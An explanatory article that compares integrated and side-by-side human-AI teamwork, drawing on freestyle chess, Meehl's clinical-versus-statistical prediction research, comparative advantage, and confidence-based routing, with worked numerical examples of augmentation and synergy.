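# Whether Human-AI Teams Work Better Integrated or Side by Side

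## What the two forms of teamwork are and how they are compared

A human-AI team is a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system working toward the same result, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a chess move. In an integrated team, the person and the AI produce each decision or piece of work together, while in a side-by-side team, each handles separate cases or tasks and hands over the results. Researchers and employers want to know which arrangement performs better, and whether either outperforms the AI working alone.

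A radiologist and an AI can read a hospital's hundred chest scans jointly. Both examine every scan, the radiologist weighs the AI's answer against their own impression, and they produce one report. The hospital can also divide the scans by a rule that sends sixty routine-looking ones to the AI and the other forty to the radiologist, so each scan is read only once. Routing means sending cases to one member of the team or the other by rule. The handover is the passing of work between them, including any briefing and checking it requires. Work can also be split within a single case, as when the AI measures a nodule and the radiologist decides on the treatment.

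Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make much the same distinction in more technical terms. They separate "judgment integration", where a person and an AI both assess a case and someone has to combine their assessments, from deferral, where an AI passes some cases to a person and only one of the two produces the final judgment.

Most working arrangements lie somewhere between these ends. When the AI gives a second opinion, the radiologist reads the scan unaided and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. The first two judgments are separate, and only the revision is joint. When the AI drafts the report and the radiologist edits it, the degree of integration depends on the editing. The report is joint if the radiologist reworks half the findings, but it is the AI's work alone if the radiologist signs it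 unread.

Experiments have not covered this scale evenly, so much more is known about people who take advice from an AI than about people who divide the work with one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between the person and the AI in advance.

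### Two meanings of "centaur"

The word "centaur" turns up throughout the writing on this subject, and it has two nearly opposite meanings.

In chess, a centaur is an integrated team of a person and an engine (a program that plays chess) who choose each move together. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced the format in 1998, apparently under the name "advanced chess". O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, traced this sense of "centaur" to a 2001 Usenet thread, where it already seemed to be in use. In freestyle chess, a later format, players can use any engines, databases and human helpers during the game. The best-known argument for integration comes from a 2005 freestyle tournament. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, class advanced chess as "Centaurian" by design, with one fused decision-maker,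 and freestyle as coordination among members who keep their own roles. Still, a freestyle team plays one move at a time and all its members can contribute to that move, so it falls on the integrated side of the scale, though it is less integrated than advanced chess.

Researchers who studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used "centaur" in the opposite sense from chess. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explained the term in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a 2023 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing. Centaur work there has "a clear line between person and machine". The consultant keeps the tasks they do best and gives the AI the tasks it does well. Mollick uses "cyborg" for someone who works in the integrated style, who might start a sentence and let the AI finish it. A chess centaur therefore resembles an office cyborg, and a finding that centaurs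 did well among the consultants would support dividing up the tasks rather than the chess model.

The meaning of "centaur" in office work has also shifted slightly. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to consultants who kept control of the whole problem and used the AI for narrow help. In an example from *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, one such consultant asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. The consultant and the AI still divide the work, but the AI's share is small. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues use a third label, "self-automator", for consultants who gave the AI the entire workflow and changed little or nothing in its output, which is very close to the AI working alone.

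### Augmentation and synergy

A team can be better than the person in it and still be worse than the AI in it, so a comparison needs two measures. Augmentation is the amount by which the team outperforms the person alone. Synergy is the amount by which the team outperforms the better of its two members working alone. If P stands for performance on some agreed measure, Ciancarini and Pareschi write them in effect as:

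augmentation = P(person + AI) − P(person)

synergy = P(person + AI) − max{P(person), P(AI)}

Either number can be negative. The two differ only when the AI is stronger than the person.

Suppose the radiologist, working alone, is right on 80 of the 100 scans, the AI, working alone, is right on 85, and both are wrong on 5. At least one of them is then right on 95 scans. Both are right on 70, only the radiologist on 10, and only the AI on 15. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can therefore score at most 95, which it would reach by always picking the right answer when the two differ.

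| Who reads the 100 scans | Right | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 80 | | |
| AI alone | 85 | | |
| Joint team, 13 of 25 disagreements settled correctly | 83 | +3 | −2 |
| Joint team, 18 of 25 disagreements settled correctly | 88 | +8 | +3 |
| Perfect selection | 95 | +15 | +10 |

The team's score depends on the 25 scans where the two disagree. The AI is right on 15 of those, so a team has to get at least 16 right to show any synergy. Tossing a coin would get about 12 or 13 right. The team that scores 83 therefore does no better than a coin toss on these scans, even though it gets three more scans right overall than the radiologist.

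Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the AI is the more accurate member and that the team always keeps an answer on which both agree. Synergy then occurs exactly when the person is right in more than half of the overrides, the cases where the person's answer replaces the AI's. The person's accuracy on scans where both agree does not affect this result.

Their data include a real case with almost the same proportions. Radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first unaided and then with advice from a simulated AI. Across 1,548 readings, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the radiologists with advice 77%. The augmentation was therefore about 1 percentage point and the synergy about minus 3, meaning the radiologists would have done better by always copying the AI. The radiologist and the AI were both initially wrong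 on 83 readings, about 5%. In 440 readings the radiologists kept their own answer when the AI's was different, and they were right in 202 of these, or 46%.

The same arithmetic applies to a side-by-side team. If 40 of the 100 scans go to the radiologist at random and the other 60 go to the AI, the expected score is 32 plus 51, which is 83 again. The team scores above 85 only if the routing rule sends the radiologist more scans from the 10 that only the radiologist gets right than from the 15 that only the AI gets right. The rule can't use either answer, because the scans are routed before they are read. A joint team knows where the radiologist and the AI disagree, but its radiologist has to read all 100 scans instead of 40.

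### Why a claim of synergy needs three measurements

Anyone who claims synergy has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the team, on comparable cases and by the same scoring. Leave out the AI alone and the team with 83 looks like a success. A large augmentation is no substitute, as two experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues make plain. They had the same design and the same AI accuracy:

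- On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Augmentation was 14 points and synergy minus 4.
- On classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Augmentation was 9 points and so was synergy.

The hotel team had the bigger improvement over its human member, and it would have done better without that member.

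Many studies don't measure how the AI performs alone. In the main experiment on the consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 people to work with no AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to prompting. No condition had GPT-4 do the tasks by itself, so the design can detect augmentation, positive or negative, but not synergy. The experiment therefore could not test Mollick's claim, in a One Useful Thing post based on it, that centaurs and cyborgs get better results than either humans or AI can alone, though the claim may be true.

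The same gap appears across many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. They gathered 1,955 comparisons between a team and a person alone, from 420 papers. Only 171 of these also had a result for the AI alone, which is needed to calculate synergy. Because the experiments scored different things, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores to put them all on one scale. Average augmentation was 0.53 and average synergy was minus 0.35. The researchers warn that experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest in other ways too.

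The third measurement has no meaning for some outcomes. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that when a study measures how much a person learns from practicing with an AI, there is no score for the AI alone. Such a study can show that the person improved, but the concept of synergy does not apply.

### Engines and Elo ratings

Chess has good measurements of all three kinds, which is one reason it comes up so often in this debate. A chess engine typically searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that scores best. Engines on ordinary desktop computers have been beating the strongest human players since the mid-2000s. The engine is therefore almost always the better member of a human-engine team, so to show synergy the team has to play better than the engine does alone.

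Players compare strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their average score, with a win worth 1 point and a draw half a point. For a player rated d points above the opponent, the usual formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.50 per game. A 100-point lead raises the expected score to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76 and a 400-point lead to 0.91. After each game or event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less.

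Augmentation and synergy can both be measured in rating points. Suppose a player is rated 2,700, an engine is rated 3,000, and the two perform at 3,050 as a team. Augmentation, the team's gain over the player alone, is 350 points. Synergy, its gain over the stronger of the two, is 50. Against the engine alone, the team would expect to score about 0.57 per game, for instance by winning 14 games in 100 and drawing the other 86. It would take many games to distinguish that advantage from luck.

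Elo ratings are comparable only among players who have faced one another, directly or through shared opponents. Engine ratings come largely from games between engines and human ratings from games between people, so the difference between an engine's rating and a person's is at best a rough guide to their relative strength. The most reliable way to test a chess team is to have it play the engine.

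### Time, cost and accountability

An organization may have good reasons to choose a less accurate form of teamwork. The random split of the scans and the weaker joint team both score 83, but the split needs well under half as much of the radiologist's reading time. A hospital with a long waiting list might prefer the split even to the joint team that scores 88. Or it might decide that the AI alone, which scores 85 at almost no cost per scan, is good enough.

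The law can rule out using the AI alone. If a doctor has to answer for every diagnosis, the comparison that matters is between the doctor with the AI and the doctor without it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a proper goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent full automation. They also note that counting correct answers gives every error the same weight. Suppose the radiologist's overrides catch two tumors that the AI missed but add four false alarms. The team scores 83 to the AI's 85, but most patients would still want the radiologist involved.

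Neither form is clearly better for accountability. When the scans are divided between a doctor and the AI, only one of them reads each scan, so it is easy to tell which one missed a tumor, but no person has looked at the AI's scans. When they read every scan together, a named doctor has seen each one, but it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a wrong report came from the doctor's judgment or the AI's advice.

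## The case for working as one unit

The argument for integrated teams predates the machines that could have tested it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a partnership of people and computers with "very close coupling". At the time, anyone who wanted a computer's help had to specify the whole problem, take it to a programmer and wait. Licklider imagined directing a battle that way. The commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer. The battle would be over by then, and the answer would fill 20 feet of paper and only suggest a tactic worth simulating.

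Licklider complained about the delay, and also that people often can't state a problem fully until they have started working on it. He thought they would solve such problems faster by trial and error, with the computer revealing flaws in their reasoning. He accepted that someone who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need symbiosis.

Licklider's evidence came from one subject, himself, which he admitted was an inadequate sample. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. For example, he spent several hours calculating to compare six sets of measurements of how noise affects the understanding of speech, because no two experimenters had defined noise in the same way. Once the figures were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He argued that nobody could have written instructions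 beforehand for an assistant to do these chores, because they came in "unforeseen and continually changing sequences".

In the partnership Licklider envisaged, people set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations, while computers run the models, plot the data and test the hypotheses. The two pass work back and forth within a single line of thought, and he expected many of their contributions to blend until no one could separate them. He conceded that machines alone might eventually dominate thinking, after an interim of perhaps 15 years, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

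### Kasparov's match in León

The first famous trial of the idea was in chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) explained that computers seemed strong where people were weak, and vice versa, so he wondered what would happen if they played as partners. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each had a PC running the engine of his choice and a database of a few million past games.

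The Independent (1998) reported that Kasparov lost the opening game but led 2½–1½ after four. The match ended 3–3, and he then won a five-minute play-off without computers. Walter Polhill (1998), in the same newspaper's *Chess* column, thought the play-off was the only decent chess in an "utterly futile exercise".

A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He attributed the change to the engines, which saved both players from tactical blunders and so canceled his advantage in calculation. On that account the engines helped Topalov more than Kasparov, though ten games are too few to establish much. Kasparov had hoped for "the highest level of chess ever played", but admitted that the games fell well short, partly because the players had little time to consult their engines. The match could not have shown synergy, because no engine played on its own.

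### The 2005 freestyle tournament

The argument became famous seven years later through the result of the PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, held on Playchess.com from May 28 to June 19, 2005, with a first prize of $10,000. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that 48 entrants from 20 countries played in a qualifier. The best of them joined grandmasters and leading computer teams in a main event of 43 entrants, and the top eight advanced to four-game knockout matches.

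Most people expected Hydra to win. This was a purpose-built chess supercomputer in Abu Dhabi, developed by the group that sponsored the event, and it entered in two versions. The main entries fared as follows:

| Entry | Who or what was playing | Main event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three PCs | 6½ out of 8, 1st | Won the tournament |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, a colleague and computers | 5½, 2nd | Lost the final |
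| Tank1 | Grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and a computer | 5½, 4th | Third place |
| Dieb Fritz | A four-processor server, no human help | 5, 6th | Lost in the quarter-finals |
| Rentner2 | International master Jörg Blauert and a computer | 5, 9th | Lost in the quarter-finals |
| Ares01 | 32-processor Hydra with human help | 4, 16th | Eliminated |
| Zor_Champ | 16-processor Hydra, no human help | 3½, 24th | Eliminated |

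ZackS played anonymously, and spectators guessed that grandmasters, perhaps even Kasparov, were supplying the moves. Kasparov denied it when ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed the winners. They were Steven Cramton, a 28-year-old school soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a 24-year-old database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, both from New Hampshire. It gave their US Chess Federation ratings as 1685 and 1398. Three days later the players' own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), put Stephen's at 1381.

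ChessBase estimated that some of their opponents were 1,000 points stronger. With a gap that large, the weaker player's expected score under the Elo formula is about one point in 300 games, so the pair's own chess skill can't explain the result. Their hardware can't explain it either. They had an AMD 3200+ and two Dell PCs with Pentium processors at 2.8 and 1.6 gigahertz, and they relied mainly on two commercial engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. But they had an unusual amount of practice. Stephen told ChessBase during the event that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server.

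In the knockout rounds they beat Blauert, Kosyrev and finally Dobrov, whose colleague was rated above 2600. The margins were narrow. They won the final 2½–1½, with one win and three draws, and in one game against Blauert they thought their position was probably lost.

Computers without human help generally did worse, but Dieb Fritz finished ahead of most of the human-engine teams in the main event before Kosyrev, using a weaker machine, knocked it out. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) took this as a sign that such teams were generally much stronger than superior hardware alone. That inference is weak because almost everybody in the field used a computer, so most quarter-finalists were bound to be teams of some kind.

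### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer playing alone and also a "strong human + machine + inferior process", which he found more remarkable. By process he meant the amateurs' skill in "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He thought this skill had made up for both the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other entrants' greater computing power.

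The tournament only indirectly supports the conclusion about the strong computer, which is a claim of synergy. ZackS did far better than the unaided Hydra, which ran on much more powerful hardware. A long match between ZackS and the strongest engine available would have tested the claim properly, but nobody staged one. Kasparov also simplified Hydra's role. He described it as no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop, but the larger Hydra was part of a human-engine team, and its operators had installed that version only two days before the event.

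The conclusion about process is harder to assess, because Kasparov said nothing about how the grandmasters worked. He seems to have inferred from their loss that their process was inferior. The phrase "weak human" is also misleading. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess, but after all those engine games they may have been among the most experienced engine users in the field. A safer conclusion is that skill with engines differs from skill at chess and could matter more in 2005.

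Luck probably doesn't fully explain ZackS's success. ZackS won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point, and ChessBase later reported that Cramton had qualified for another freestyle final. A team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, in April 2006 (ChessBase, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006).

### How a freestyle team chose a move

Cramton and Stephen's account of their method shows what integration involved in practice, beginning before the game. For the decisive third game of the final, they picked an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games and that they thought Dobrov would not expect. They also chose the order of their moves to steer him toward the line they knew best. Dobrov played his first few moves instantly and then slowed to two or three minutes a move, so they concluded that he was no longer following his own preparation.

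Once they reached a position that was new to them, they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions and from moves the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a promising continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly Shredder's and Fritz's.

ZackS spent longest on the lines that needed deeper analysis. An engine looks only a limited number of moves ahead, so it can miss a danger just beyond that. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect, and ZackS considered getting around it one of their strengths. The usual remedy is to play the line forward on an analysis board and restart the engine from there. Suppose an engine scores a candidate move at +0.5, an advantage of half a pawn. The players try the opponent's two most plausible replies, let the engine search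 again after each, and get +0.6 and −0.4. A good opponent will choose the second reply, so the candidate is worth −0.4 and a different move may be better.

Each side had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. The decisive game lasted 58 moves, so each side had an average of about 77 seconds a move. ZackS played the opening from preparation and had gained two minutes by move 16, when Dobrov had about 54 minutes left. ZackS used up that lead in the middle of the game, testing which plans worked. Time pressure also hurt them at times. In the match with Blauert, they argued over a promising position and missed the best continuation. A member of a later freestyle team told ChessBase that success required a "strict division of tasks", which his team had failed to keep up in the fast tie-break games.

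Finally, someone had to choose which move to play. On move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The players moved their queen instead, because they judged that Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They made the pawn move on the next turn. In a game against Blauert, the spectators' engines all chose a particular rook move, but ZackS played it three turns later, when ChessBase's commentator considered it much stronger. In both games the team differed from these engines mainly on timing. The players explained the queen move themselves, but the idea against Blauert could equally have come from a longer search by one of their own engines.

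### From freestyle chess to a forecast about work

In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess to forecast changes in jobs. Farnam Street's *Average Is Over* summarizes his reasoning, with extracts from the book and interviews. Cowen said a practiced person with an engine would usually beat an engine alone, although engines were much stronger than people. He expected machine intelligence to spread through other kinds of work in the same way. He argued that income goes to whatever is scarce, and that people whose skills add something to the machine's, "even if only by a small bit", would be scarce. Their pay would rise, while people who competed with the machine would fall behind.

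Cowen also argued that the best freestyle teams often lacked the best players, because strong players are too tempted to override the engine. Good teams ran two or three programs and investigated the points where the programs' recommendations differed. Similarly, he thought patients might do better with a modest doctor who is willing to let the machine's diagnosis stand. The person in such a team defers most of the time, so the team's value depends on a few well-chosen questions and overrides.

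In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue more broadly that businesses and individuals must learn to "race with machines". They illustrate the opposite attitude with a chess story, which Thomas Friedman retold in *Like it or not, the 'Second Machine Age' is upon us*. When asked how he would prepare for a match against a computer, the Dutch grandmaster Jan Hein Donner replied, "I would bring a hammer." Racing with machines doesn't require integration, though. An accountant who leaves all the bookkeeping to software and concentrates on clients is also racing with machines.

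Brynjolfsson (2022) later gave a different reason for preferring teams. *The Turing Trap* argues that AI creates far more value when it helps people do new things than when it imitates them. When machines copy what people already do, workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power. In his view, technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. This argument is about who benefits from AI, so it could hold even in a job where the AI alone performs slightly better than the team.

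### Scoring the team instead of the AI

*Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues that researchers should make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. The term covers any such pair, however they share the work. Most benchmarks test an AI alone, which rewards developers for replacing people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want developers to compete over how well people perform with their systems.

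Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, expresses the team's performance Y as a function of two inputs, the computing budget K and the minutes of human time L:

Y = f(K, L)

A claim of synergy requires measuring the performance of the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the team, f(K, L).

The function also gives the value of one more minute of human time, ∂f/∂L. Suppose an AI reads scans with a score of 85. One minute of a radiologist's time per scan raises the score to 87, and nine more minutes raise it only to 88. A hospital might pay for the first minute but not the other nine, an option it would miss if it only compared the team's score with the AI's.

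Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose a way to measure human-AI teams, but their own evaluations are still in preparation, so they have not yet shown that teams perform better. They expect people to help most on tasks where some steps suit the person and others suit the AI. A side-by-side team could also do well on such a test.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that an AI tuned to be accurate when working alone can be a worse teammate, because people struggle to predict when it will fail. If so, today's benchmarks may understate what teams could achieve with an AI built for teamwork.

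### What the argument assumes

The case for integration rests on three assumptions, and it weakens if any of them fails.

*The person and the AI make different mistakes.* Otherwise the radiologist in the earlier example would have had nothing to add to the AI's readings. Licklider based his hopes on the differences between people and computers, and Kasparov on the contrast between human strategy and machine calculation. Integration may also help when both the person and the AI are wrong at first. A team that only chooses between two finished answers is then stuck, but a freestyle team's players and engines may find a move during joint analysis that none of them suggested at the start.

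*The person can tell when the AI is wrong.* A team that chooses between its members' answers can beat a stronger AI only if most of the person's overrides are right. Freestyle players had unusual help with this because they could see where their engines disagreed, and could play a doubtful line forward and check again. Even so, Cowen found it difficult. He knew that he was most likely to improve on Shredder in complex strategic positions, some endgames, questionable openings, and positions where the program put too much weight on winning material, but he admitted that he couldn't always tell whether the engine's limited search depth was the real problem.

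*Partners who work closely notice things they would miss in a handover.* Only this assumption favors integration over dividing the work. If Cowen's list of Shredder's weak spots were complete, he could play those positions himself and leave the rest to the engine. Integration is worth the extra effort when the important clue appears only during the work. On move 18 of the decisive game, Cramton and Stephen were about to make a queen move they had prepared at home. They checked it once more and found that a different square would keep Dobrov's rook out of play. But each game took two people and three computers, and Cramton wrote that it left them "physically and mentally exhausted".

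*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* suggests an experiment in which software developers would fix real faults in open-source programs under four conditions: the developer alone, the AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Comparing the last two conditions would come close to measuring how much working closely together adds.

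## The case for dividing the work

Nine years before Licklider described his partnership, ten American psychologists considered how to split a job between people and machines. The US Air Navigation Development Board wanted a research plan for air traffic control, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the result. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed what each did better at the time:

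| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
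| Reasoning inductively, from many cases to a principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some of the entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them their instrument panel. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start leveling the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would need.

The list suggests giving each job to whichever member does it better. Other remarks by Fitts and colleagues favor separate jobs. They noted that a person doing demanding mental work can attend to only one problem at a time. They also thought that decisions should be made close to the source of the information, to keep communication short. A pilot knows how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, and a ground controller knows about the traffic over a wide area, so each should decide different things.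 Fitts and colleagues were writing about two people, but the reasoning applies equally to a person and an AI.

Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Computers now recognize patterns and generalize from examples, so at least two entries on their list of human strengths are out of date. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that engineers went on using such lists, which acquired the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Comparing people and machines job by job still makes sense, but designers have to redo the comparison for each new machine.

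### When the AI is better at everything

Even if the AI is better at every job, the person can still be worth employing because of what economists call comparative advantage. If the AI's time is scarce, each hour it spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on another. The person should therefore take the job where the AI's lead is smallest, which frees the AI for the job where its lead is largest.

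*Comparative advantage of humans and AI*, an essay on a personal website, imagines an AI that is 10 times better than a person at cleaning data and twice as good at interpreting it. Suppose that in an hour the person can clean one data set or write one interpretation, while the AI can clean ten data sets or write two interpretations of the same quality. A finished report needs one of each. In a six-hour day they could produce:

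| Arrangement | Reports |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 |
| Person and AI each write whole reports | 13 |
| Person only cleans data, AI does the rest | 11 |
| Person only interprets, AI does the rest | 15 |

In the best arrangement, the person writes six interpretations. The AI cleans all 15 data sets in an hour and a half and spends the rest of the day writing the other nine. The person is slower than the AI at both jobs but still adds five reports a day. A person who only cleans data adds just one.

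This argument depends on the AI's time being scarce. The AI takes 36 minutes to produce a report alone, so it could produce the five extra reports in three more hours. The person's six hours are therefore worth no more than three hours of the AI's time. If an hour of the AI costs $40, an employer could pay the person up to $20 an hour. If it costs $1, the limit is 50 cents, and the employer will usually run the AI for longer instead.

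Restrepo (2025) derives a similar limit for a whole economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the human work, though people may keep some work that isn't essential for growth. How soon this limit would matter depends on how scarce computing power remains. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that demand for computing power rises faster than its unit cost falls, which keeps it scarce relative to human labor. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange with the economics blogger, one side points out that comparative advantage needs a constraint specific to one producer, such as a limit on how much computing capacity anyone can build. The other asks why people wouldn't invest in building more.

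A single hospital or office can ignore most of this debate if it can buy as much AI time as it wants at a low price, because the AI's time then isn't scarce for that employer, whatever happens in the wider economy. The example also assumed that both team members interpret scans equally well. If a radiologist is less accurate than the AI on every kind of scan, assigning any scans to the radiologist would lower the hospital's accuracy. When AI capacity is cheap, anyone who argues that side-by-side work improves accuracy has to identify cases where the person is better.

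### Meehl and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument against using intuition to find those cases. He compared clinical judgment, meaning any informal assessment by a specialist, with statistical rules based on how similar cases had turned out. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible outcomes and data that a machine could process.

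In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting their high-school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Five counselors, four with doctorates, did no better than the clerk, although they had the same two numbers plus an interview, a personality inventory and several more tests. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict he was about inclusion, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinical ones or better, according to extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Later reviews had similar results. Recht describes one from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were more accurate by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in less than 6%.

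Recht argues that this follows almost automatically from scoring predictions on average. Take a group of cases with identical data, and let q be the share of them in which the answer turns out to be yes. A rule that gives every case in the group the same answer can expect to be right in this share of them:

best average accuracy = max{q, 1 − q}

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 70 of them will stay out of trouble after release. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who tries to pick out the 30 failures, but has no information that distinguishes them, will be right about 58 times (70% of the 70 successes and 30% of the 30 failures). To do better than the rule, the psychiatrist needs relevant information that the rule doesn't use. But the rule is based on past rates, so it becomes outdated when the population changes.

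Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes have information that the rule leaves out. In his example, a statistical table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so a clinician who knows about the injury should ignore the 90% and predict that he'll stay home.

The broken leg justifies overriding the table because anyone can check it, the table leaves it out, and it almost settles the question. A feeling that the professor has seemed tired lately has none of these advantages. If a clinician said "This time I'm surer," Meehl advised looking up how often that clinician had been right when feeling surer, and ignoring the clinician if that record was worse than the table's.

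Suppose a formula is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A clinician who may override it only for a listed, checkable fact does so three times, is right each time, and raises the total to 88. A second clinician, who may override it for any reason, makes the same three corrections but also overrides the formula on a hunch in 15 other cases and is right in five of them. The hunches fix five errors and introduce ten, so the second clinician's total is 83, which is worse than the formula alone.

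Meehl's book also has some direct evidence on mixing judgments, from a study of 543 new students and 14 counselors. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. Counselors who were poor predictors improved to the level of the good ones when they could use the formula, so the combination showed augmentation but not synergy.

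In another study, skilled readers of case files used initial interviews to predict which clients would make progress. Their overall predictions were worthless, and they didn't agree with one another. But when the same readers rated specific features of each interview and a crude formula combined the ratings, the result correlated at 0.52 with actual progress in a new sample of 47 clients. The readers were good at observing these features but bad at combining them into a prediction. This supports dividing the work within a case, with a person recording what they see and a formula making the prediction.

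Meehl's evidence is a limited argument for side-by-side teams. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, so his results have little bearing on tasks like planning a treatment or writing a report. They also support using the formula alone wherever broken-leg exceptions are rare. Collins (2017), in *Humans vs algorithms*, contrasted this research with the freestyle chess story and suggested that, if Meehl's pattern is the usual one, algorithms will steadily replace people decision by decision. People would keep a role where they supply information, where algorithms can't yet work, or where society doesn't want to give up control.

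### Routing by confidence

A broken-leg rule works only if someone notices the exception. Alternatively, the AI can sort the cases by its confidence, a score for how likely its answer is to be right. The AI reads every case, decides those where its confidence is above a threshold, and passes the rest to a person, who decides them alone.

Suppose an AI is confident on 80 of 100 cases and unsure on 20. It is 95% accurate on the confident ones and 60% accurate on the others. The person is 80% accurate on both groups:

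| | 80 confident cases | 20 unsure cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Person alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| AI keeps the 80, person takes the 20 | 76 | 16 | 92 |

The team gets 92 right, which is four more than the AI alone and twelve more than the person alone. The synergy comes entirely from the cases that change hands:

gain over the AI alone = cases sent × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

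In this example, the gain is 20 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 4. The person improves the result by reading only a fifth of the cases, even though they are worse than the AI overall.

An integrated team could catch the four errors that the AI makes on its confident cases, which nobody checks under routing, but this would be hard. Suppose these are yes-or-no questions, and the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the person also read the 80 confident cases, the two would disagree on about 18 of them. The person would be right on about three and wrong on about 15. To gain anything, the person would have to recognize the three and accept the AI's answer on most of the other 15. Routing avoids mistaken overrides because the person doesn't review those cases.

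*The AI has to be more accurate when it is more confident.* If its scores were random, the 20 cases it handed over would be no harder for it than the rest, and it would have got 88% of them right. Giving them to a person who is 80% accurate would lower the expected number of correct answers from 88 to 86.4. The scores can still be useful if they are wrong as percentages. An AI that reports 99% confidence on cases it gets right 95% of the time, and 90% confidence on cases it gets right 60% of the time, is overconfident, but a threshold between 90% and 99% still separates the two groups. Whoever sets the threshold should use the AI's measured accuracy at each confidence level rather than the confidence it reports.

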